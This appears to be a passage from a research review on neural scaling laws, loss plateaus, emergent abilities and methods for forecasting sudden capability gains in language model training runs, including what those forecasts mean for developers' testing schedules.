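Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the same idea to explain scaling laws, the smooth curves that relate a model's loss to its size, its data or its training time. They make three assumptions:

1. Prediction breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
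2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The loss then depends only on how many quanta a model has.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law. The k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that token from b to a. Once a model has learned n quanta, its remaining excess loss comes from all the others:

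L(n) − a = (b − a) · Σ(k>n) p(k) ∝ n^(−α)

The loss follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each quantum all at once. If the time to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/p(k), the model learns about S^(1/(α+1)) quanta in S training steps, and the excess loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks with α = 0.4, using small networks without attention. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, while the total loss fell smoothly. But the time to learn a task of frequency p grew as p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1). The hundredth most common task was about 630 times rarer than the most common one, but by this relation it took only about 185 times as long to learn. The total loss therefore fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

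### Does the model describe language models?

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of finished Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This fits the quantization model if most tokens depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

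Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta of a small Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens whose gradients were similar. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Given how the loss of the Pythia models falls with size, the group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, which they consider within the margin of error because the method is uncertain by at least 0.2. On the parity tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1. The agreement is therefore weak support. It also has no bearing on induction heads, because Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text.

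The predictions for training time also fit poorly. The exponent for model size in Pythia was 0.083, so the exponent for training steps should be 0.083/1.083, or 0.077. The measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06, so loss fell more slowly than predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that loss usually falls faster than predicted, as it did on the parity tasks. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn the n-th skill can be proportional to n. The exponents for size and training steps are then equal, which the paper finds more consistent with published results.

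The assumption that quanta are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for leaving out how skills build on one another. Minniti and colleagues include this by making the time to learn a skill proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the skill is useful and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the model can already do. In one experiment, they varied how common composite tasks were relative to their simpler component tasks. When both were about equally common, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently directly rather than through their components.

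A power law in the loss also does not show that skills are discrete. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls as the amount of data grows, using two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. The formula has no free parameters and matched the results of models trained on two text collections. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* derives power laws both from discrete skills and from smooth approximation, depending on the structure of the data.

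The quantization model can be useful even if it isn't literally true. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to motivate a formula for how model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the loss.

### Searching for hidden breakthroughs

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes beneath a smooth loss without deciding in advance which skills to measure. Since a token may depend on several skills, they split each change in its loss into parts that come from movement along different directions in weight space. For a token x and a direction b of length 1, the part that belongs to b is approximately

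[b · ∇L(x; θ(t))] × [b · (θ(t+1) − θ(t))]

The first bracket is how steeply the token's loss changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b between two checkpoints. If the loss falls by 2 nats per unit of movement and the weights move 0.1 units, movement along b accounts for a drop of 0.2 nats. The full method, POLCA, adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives a "projected loss" curve for each token and direction, and a clustering algorithm then groups tokens with similar curves.

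Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions by going through the checkpoints in order. At each checkpoint, they added the direction in which the loss curved most, among those perpendicular to the directions already chosen.

"Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training" first tests POLCA on a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but didn't isolate carrying a 1. In the best cluster for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster.

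They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on 115 million tokens of Wikipedia. Of the 30 directions, 26 lowered the loss on average, and 22 of these had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained cases where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence, and another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". Some projected losses changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Clustering the ordinary losses revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

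### Could the choice of directions create breakthroughs?

Projected loss can drop suddenly without the model predicting anything better. For example, between two checkpoints, movement along one direction might lower the loss on a token by 0.5 nats while movement along another raises it by 0.5. The projected loss along the first direction would then show a breakthrough, although the token's total loss hasn't changed.

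Kangaslahti and colleagues selected their data in a way that makes such cases more likely to look like learning. They discarded directions along which the average projected loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they also discarded the tokens whose projected loss rose (47% of tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 53% in the text experiment), so all the remaining curves fall by construction.

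Their count of hidden breakthroughs also sets no minimum size. A cluster counts if its curves' sharpest bends come, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off, and every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it is tiny.

They did compare several ways of splitting the loss, but only on the arithmetic task:

| How the loss was split | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Directions of highest curvature | 35.5% |
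| The same method, with checkpoints in random order | 30.4% |
| Random directions | 3.1% |
| Individual weights | 1.9% |
| Not split | 0% |

The low figure for random directions shows that splitting the loss does not by itself create many late breakthroughs. Choosing directions of high curvature makes a large difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether this is because skills develop along those directions or because the loss is more likely to jump along them for reasons unrelated to skills.

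Researchers could check whether an apparent breakthrough is real by taking a checkpoint from just after it, undoing only the change in its weights along the relevant direction, and testing the model on new examples of the same kind. If the breakthrough was real, the model should get worse at these examples and not at others.

### What a single task leaves out

Averaging the loss over many skills hides plateaus without changing their length. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that training on a mix of tasks shortens the plateaus themselves. They trained 12-layer transformers to infer a function from examples. Each sequence contains inputs paired with their outputs, and the model must predict the output for each new input. The function changes from sequence to sequence, but all functions in a task are of the same type, such as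 linear functions or parities of a few hidden bits.

Every batch had 64 sequences, divided equally among the tasks, so each task in a mixture of six got a sixth of the data per step. Kim and colleagues scaled the loss on each task to be about 1 during the plateau and counted the plateau as over once the loss fell below 0.8. The table gives the average number of steps until the plateau ended.

| Task | Alone | In mixtures of three | All six together |
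|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 4,800 | 1,900 |
| Sparse linear regression | 33,800 | 5,300 | 1,900 |
| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 5,100 | 2,400 |
| Leaky ReLU regression | 9,700 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| Parity of two hidden bits | over 1,000,000 | 6,600 | 2,300 |
| Parity of three hidden bits | over 1,000,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |

Linear regression took about 2.3 million sequences to leave the plateau when trained alone, but about 20,000 linear regression sequences when trained in the mixture of six tasks.

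Mixing tasks also shortened plateaus in Mamba and in Hyena, another network without standard attention, so the effect doesn't depend on how attention heads learn. It also appeared in tasks made from English words. A model that had to work out from examples which of four words to select was stuck for over 180,000 steps, but for only 3,200 when it also trained on a version with two words. A task based on random formal languages was an exception. Mixing it with quadratic regression shortened the plateau on the regression task but not on the formal language task.

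During the plateau, the models could already identify the type of task. They gave the best answer possible without using the examples to work out the particular function. Hoogland and colleagues' regression model went through a similar stage.

Kim and colleagues think the tasks share some structure that is hard to learn. To test this, they took models that had just left the plateau on one task and trained them on another, and the plateau on the new task was shorter. They don't know what the shared structure is, but it isn't just an induction head, because models that had first learned a lookup task that induction heads can solve had no significant advantage on the other tasks.

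The frequency of the shared structure can't explain the gain either. If all the tasks need it, then every sequence in a single-task batch already uses it, and mixing in other tasks doesn't make it more common. In Minniti and colleagues' terms, mixing must lower the difficulty κ rather than raise the frequency p. Kim and colleagues suggest that seeing the same structure in different combinations makes it easier to learn. They have no proof, but they reproduced the effect in a two-layer network without sequences or attention.

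### Data with hierarchical structure

Synthetic tasks also usually lack the nested structure of text, in which a topic shapes paragraphs and paragraphs shape sentences. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether this kind of structure produces the circuits found in language models.

In the smaller experiment, each sequence had 16 segments. Each segment contained six clue tokens, followed by a fixed cue marker and a token to predict. This last token depended on one hidden variable for the segment and another for the whole sequence. A "flat" version of the data removed the sequence-wide variable but kept similar token statistics. Across ten pairs of models, those trained on the original, hierarchical data scored much higher for induction heads and function vectors. They also showed more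 of the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

The larger experiment used models with 17 million weights. One trained on a grammar that builds documents from sections, paragraphs and sentences, and another on n-gram data without that structure. Induction heads appeared at around step 6,000 in the grammar model and never in the n-gram model. The heads' later development resembled that in OLMo-1B, a language model trained on real text. Function vectors in the grammar model also began to strengthen sharply at about the same time, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads come much later than induction heads in real language models.

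Hierarchy may matter here mainly because it makes copying useful. In the smaller experiment, the same cue marker precedes every token the model has to predict, so an induction head can find an earlier marker and copy the token after it. Copying helps when a variable shared across the sequence makes those tokens similar, and helps much less when that variable is removed. In the grammar, each document has its own set of common words, so the same words keep recurring. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads also form on artificial sequences with plenty of repetition and no nested structure, so hierarchy doesn't seem necessary for them to form.

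The grammar also doesn't reproduce how fast models learn from text. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula for text predicts that induction heads will start to form after about 920 updates. In the grammar model, they took more than six times as long.

It is unclear whether the hierarchical data gave a smooth loss curve. Rohweder and colleagues describe sharp drops in the grammar model's loss in their main text and an appendix, but their caption for the loss graph attributes the plateau and drops to the n-gram model. If the text is right, nested structure alone isn't enough to hide a plateau.

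### Averaging or shorter plateaus?

Averaging better explains why the total loss falls smoothly. Chang and colleagues saw sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens while the total fell smoothly, and some Pythia models improved abruptly on individual prompts late in training. Mixing tasks does not by itself smooth the curve. The six tasks that Kim and colleagues mixed all left their plateaus between about 1,900 and 3,200 steps, so their combined loss still stayed level and then dropped. If anything, a shared bottleneck makes drops more visible, because many skills improve at once when it goes away.

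Shorter plateaus could instead explain why text models learn some skills quickly. Averaging can't account for the huge gap between the timing predicted by Zucchet and colleagues' recall formula and the timing of induction heads in text, because Aoyama and colleagues measured the heads directly. The variety of text may help shorten plateaus, but Kim and colleagues didn't train on ordinary text, and the extra predictions and repetition in longer texts also speed up learning.

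An experiment could measure how much variety shortens plateaus by training on batches with a fixed number of recall sequences, filling the rest with either ordinary text or random tokens, and tracking the loss on the recall sequences alone. The recall plateau should be shorter with text if variety shortens plateaus, and equally long in both cases if text only hides them. A third set of runs could use text but exclude copyable tokens from the loss, as Şahin and colleagues did. If the plateau were still shorter than with random tokens, something in text other than practice at copying would have to be shortening it.

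## Can these mechanisms help anticipate sudden capability gains in large models?

Researchers can now forecast one abrupt change in an individual training run, the formation of induction heads in small transformers trained on synthetic languages. The forecast depends on knowing which part of the circuit forms first. Nobody has identified a circuit that developers could watch for signs of the abilities that would worry them in a large model, such as writing malicious software. Methods that don't need a known circuit give short warnings, or apply only to abilities that some model already has.

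### Three kinds of jump

"Emergence" can mean a jump in capability during one training run, between models of different sizes, or from one product release to the next. Plateau mechanisms concern jumps during a training run. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists other uses of the word, including for abilities that nobody trained a model to have.

A jump in capability between model sizes is measured by comparing finished models, so it doesn't show that anything happened abruptly during training. Suppose a skill improves gradually over hundreds of billions of tokens, starting at 500 billion tokens in a large model and at 2 trillion in a small one. If training stops at 1 trillion tokens for both, the large model has much of the skill and the small one has none.

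Jumps between releases are even weaker evidence about pretraining. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. At the time, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the adapted setup accounts for about 30 points. The rest of the gain could come from pretraining, from the later training that teaches models to reason and act, or from both. The scores also come from different models trained in different ways, so the jump doesn't show a plateau ending within one training run, even though it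 looks like that on a graph.

Google DeepMind's internal index of capability, a broader measure, rose more evenly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the rate was steady, and that the lab attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. A jump on a single test may not show up in such an index, much as a jump in a single skill does not show up in the total loss. The index also reflects everything that goes into a model. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

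### Does the choice of metric create jumps between sizes?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

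A model's failure on a task can mislead forecasters. GPT-3 performed at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion weights, beat chance without the major changes they had proposed.

Jumps like these may come from the way researchers score the answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If errors are independent, then

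probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, a steady rise in p looks abrupt on the first measure but not on the second:

| p | Whole answer right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. On a larger test set, even the smallest models got some answers right. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

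Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They said this didn't let them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

Some jumps still appear under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct option, and the models still stayed at chance before improving. The Brier score, another continuous measure, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It improved early, but only to about 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of one quarter, so the models had learned to guess evenly without knowing more of the answers.

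Some tasks are also impossible for a small model, whichever metric is used. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the problem's difficulty. Induction is a familiar example, since an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form the circuit for it.

The choice of metric explains many, but not all, of the reported jumps between model sizes. It explains less about jumps during training, because the induction bump appears in the loss, a continuous measure, and copying in one Pythia run appeared as a jump in the probability itself.

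A jump that comes from the choice of metric can still matter for safety. If a task takes 100 steps and every step has to succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate for the whole task from 0.6% to 37%. A developer who measured only completed tasks would have almost no warning of this jump. Measuring single steps could provide that warning, which is a good reason to track partial progress whether or not the jump counts as "emergence".

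### Two groups of outcomes

Chance can also produce a jump between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition problems with up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some runs adding the longer numbers well and others failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

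Researchers usually train one model per size, which makes such a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line from 13.5% to 81.5%. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that the graph shows a single jump from 5% to 90%, and the size at which it appears is largely luck. In most of the other cases the score goes up and down, which researchers could mistake for noise in the test.

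The split into two groups did appear abruptly in the addition task, when the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

A decline in accuracy with model size can also reflect a lower chance that a run succeeds. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider, because the share of successful runs did the same. Accuracy among the successful runs kept rising with width.

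The metric doesn't explain these results. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously as the model improves. The addition runs still formed two groups.

They found similar splits in a language task, where small transformers turned statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit the training questions. With three layers and one mixture of training sentences, accuracy on questions where the rules give different answers clustered around 70%. With six layers, models from most seeds followed the correct rule every time and some never did.

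Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored close to or above the 25% expected from guessing. With a 1.5-billion-weight version of the model, no group of runs stayed near zero at 10%.

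This is limited evidence about pretraining. All the runs shared the same pretrained lower layers, and the low group had failed at a modest skill, producing answers in the multiple-choice format. In full pretraining runs, seeds may matter more for narrow skills than for broad abilities. The Pythia seeds scored alike on broad abilities, while Baherwani and colleagues saw narrow skills appear at very different times. A run that seems to have failed to learn a skill at one checkpoint may therefore learn it later.

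If outcomes vary this way, the best possible forecast for a single large run is a probability. A developer who says the next model "will" gain some ability is claiming more than repeated runs would support.

### Watching for the first part of a circuit

Aoyama and colleagues' timing formula can be used before training starts to predict when induction heads will form, but its prediction is the same for every seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the differences between seeds by tracking the previous-token head, the earlier part of the induction circuit.

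Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on a synthetic language, with identical settings but different seeds. An alarm went off when a first-layer head put at least 10% of its attention on the previous token. The alarm was meant to predict when repetition would lower the model's loss on repeated sequences by at least 2 nats, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed.

Across seeds, the alarms went off in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the run. A threshold on the training loss ranked the seeds just as well but came only 50 steps before the event, when the change was already under way. Correlation alone is therefore a poor way to judge a forecast, because it doesn't measure how early the warning comes.

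A useful alarm must also avoid false positives. Howe trained 15 more models that could not develop induction, either because the data had no repetition or because the model had one layer, and none triggered the alarm. With its rule fixed in advance, the method then predicted the event within a 300-step range in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different synthetic language.

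The rule failed in two later experiments. In the first, Howe designed a language in which the previous token itself helps determine the next one. Previous-token heads formed in all ten models that could not develop induction, so the alarm was false in all ten. Howe fixed the alarm by also requiring a slight early improvement in copying at the same test. The combined alarm went off in none of the ten blocked models and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the others.

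The previous token is also useful by itself in ordinary pretraining text, so previous-token heads may form whether or not induction heads follow. A warning based on those heads alone would probably be unreliable in a language model.

In the second experiment, halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and event more than twice as long. A fixed warning of 975 steps no longer worked, but the ratio held. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the event, so

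t(event) ≈ 1.19 × t(alarm)

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict the change between steps 5,550 and 6,800. Howe fixed this range and tested it at a new learning rate, where it held in all five runs. Why the ratio should be so stable is unknown.

Barez and colleagues described nearly all evidence on early warning signs as retrospective, and these forecasts are an exception. But they cover only one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial data. For language models trained on text, Howe could check only the order of events in public checkpoints. The previous-token head appeared before copying in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had such a head but no measurable copying. By the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, copying was well established. Howe's ratio implies that the change came before about 1.4 billion tokens,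 but these checkpoints are too far apart to test that.

The same checkpoints also test the timing formula. All five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined made the change by about 2.1 billion tokens, although the models differed in size. This supports the finding that batch size and context length matter more than model size. The formula predicts that the rise starts at 820 million tokens, but Howe found almost no induction at 1.07 billion, so the prediction is somewhat early.

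For other abilities, researchers would first have to find the circuit and learn which part of it forms early. A monitor could also fail to give a warning if training methods change. In Howe's grokking experiments, the monitor with the fewest false alarms under normal training gave no warning once interventions changed how the weights grew.

### Loss thresholds

Forecasting from the total loss doesn't require knowledge of circuits. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave them 12 tests. Models with equal losses scored about equally well, regardless of size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, the similar Chinese test C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2,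 then began to climb.

Since the loss falls predictably with model size, a threshold η can be turned into a minimum size. If the loss of a model with N weights is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where the other symbols are constants fitted to smaller models, the ability appears at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The threshold η is known only after some model has crossed it, so the method has no threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown. Du and colleagues also note that losses from different text collections or tokenizers aren't comparable, so one developer can't simply reuse a threshold measured by another.

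A later test on a synthetic problem is mostly consistent with them. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume a sequence from earlier in the context. Models of different sizes learned this at about the same loss, except for the smallest model in one setting.

Other results suggest that loss doesn't fully determine ability. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the distribution of losses on ordinary training text across seeds had a single smooth peak, but the seeds' MMLU results split into groups. Runs with nearly the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability. The two OLMo models that Mircea and colleagues compared also differed on standard tests at the same loss. A loss threshold may describe typical runs well but fail for the particular run a developer cares about.

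Du and colleagues' results also don't show that these abilities arrive suddenly during training. Scores climbed gradually below the threshold. The checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart, around 17 times the length of the induction bump in Olsson and colleagues' models.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

A small model that fails a test may pass it after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to forecast when larger models would pass without fine-tuning. They describe performance on a task as

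performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is how fast the score then rises, and E is the loss at which improvement starts. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, so a weaker model begins to succeed. More fine-tuning examples move it further. If D is the number of examples, they found that

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

fits the shift well, with k, a and C fitted to the data. The forecast comes from extending this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

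Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and compared its forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss on all four tests. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded with about a quarter of the necessary computing power on MMLU and GSM8K, and with about half on CommonsenseQA and the grammar test CoLA.

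These forecasts are less strict than Howe's blind tests, because the larger models already existed and Snell and colleagues compared alternative formulas on the same four tasks. Their one forecast about an unknown outcome concerned APPS, a difficult programming test on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that improvement would start at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-weight model. A model trained on the same data would need about 325 billion weights to reach that loss, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

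The example also shows how precise a loss forecast has to be. A difference of 0.15 nats corresponds to a model more than four times as large. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats, which Snell and colleagues count as a successful forecast, corresponds to nearly a factor of three in model size.

Snell and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning works by speeding up a change inside the model or by bringing out an ability that is already there. The plateau mechanisms suggest a way to test this. If a model lacks only a few attention patterns, as Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiments suggest for some Pythia checkpoints, then fine-tuning should change those patterns far more than the rest of the network. Patching the fine-tuned patterns into the original model would then recover most of the gain from fine-tuning. If it recovered little, the forecast would depend on something else, and knowledge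 of plateaus would not improve it.

| Method | What a developer needs | Warning in tests so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing formula (Aoyama and colleagues) | Batch size and context length | A date before training, within about a factor of two | Covers only induction heads and ignores seeds |
| Early part of a circuit (Howe) | A known circuit | About 16% of the time to the change | Works in small models on synthetic data |
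| Loss threshold (Du and colleagues) | Another model that has crossed it | As far ahead as the loss is predictable | Unavailable for new abilities |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Examples of the task | 2 to 4 times the computing power | Few tests on unknown outcomes |

### How often a developer would have to test

A warning sign helps only if someone measures it after it appears and before the change. By Howe's ratio, if the sign appears after 100 billion tokens, the change comes at about 119 billion. A developer who tests at every doubling of training tokens has about a 25% chance of testing within that window, since ln 1.19 / ln 2 is 0.25. With tests at every fourfold increase, the chance is about 13%. Testing at every 10% increase would always catch the sign in time in a typical run, but would take about seven tests per doubling.

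Developers can save checkpoints much more often than they publish them, so how often they can test a model depends mainly on the time and effort each test takes. Measuring attention on repeated random tokens takes seconds, while a serious test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may need fine-tuning, specialised software and expert time. Developers could reasonably run quick internal measures continuously and use them to decide when to run the more demanding tests, but they would again need to know what to measure.

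A single early test isn't enough either, because abilities can fade. In the smallest Pythia model that Howe examined, the induction score rose to 0.93, then fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

Test schedules also limit what a developer's safety policy can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical" and "tracked" capability levels and sets out a process for identifying risks, mitigating them, and deciding whether to accept the risk that remains. If a model gains an ability between two tests, such a process can respond only after the second. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in training compute. Snell and colleagues' best forecasts would just reach the next test, while their weaker ones would cover only a twofold increase.

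It isn't feasible to repeat the main run for the largest models to measure the role of chance, and a few repeats would reveal little anyway. If five runs all fail to develop an ability, the true chance of success in each run could still be as high as 45%, because five failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time. After ten failures, the chance of success could still be as high as 26%.

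Developers could more easily afford to repeat runs with smaller models. Twenty runs that each use 1% of the main run's compute would together use 20% as much compute as the main run. They would show whether outcomes split into groups at that size, and repeating them at a few sizes would show how the share of successes changes. Howe's method needs cases where the ability is absent to measure false alarms, and the developer could create these by removing the relevant training data from some of the runs. These runs can't test the assumption that the trend continues up to the size of the main model.
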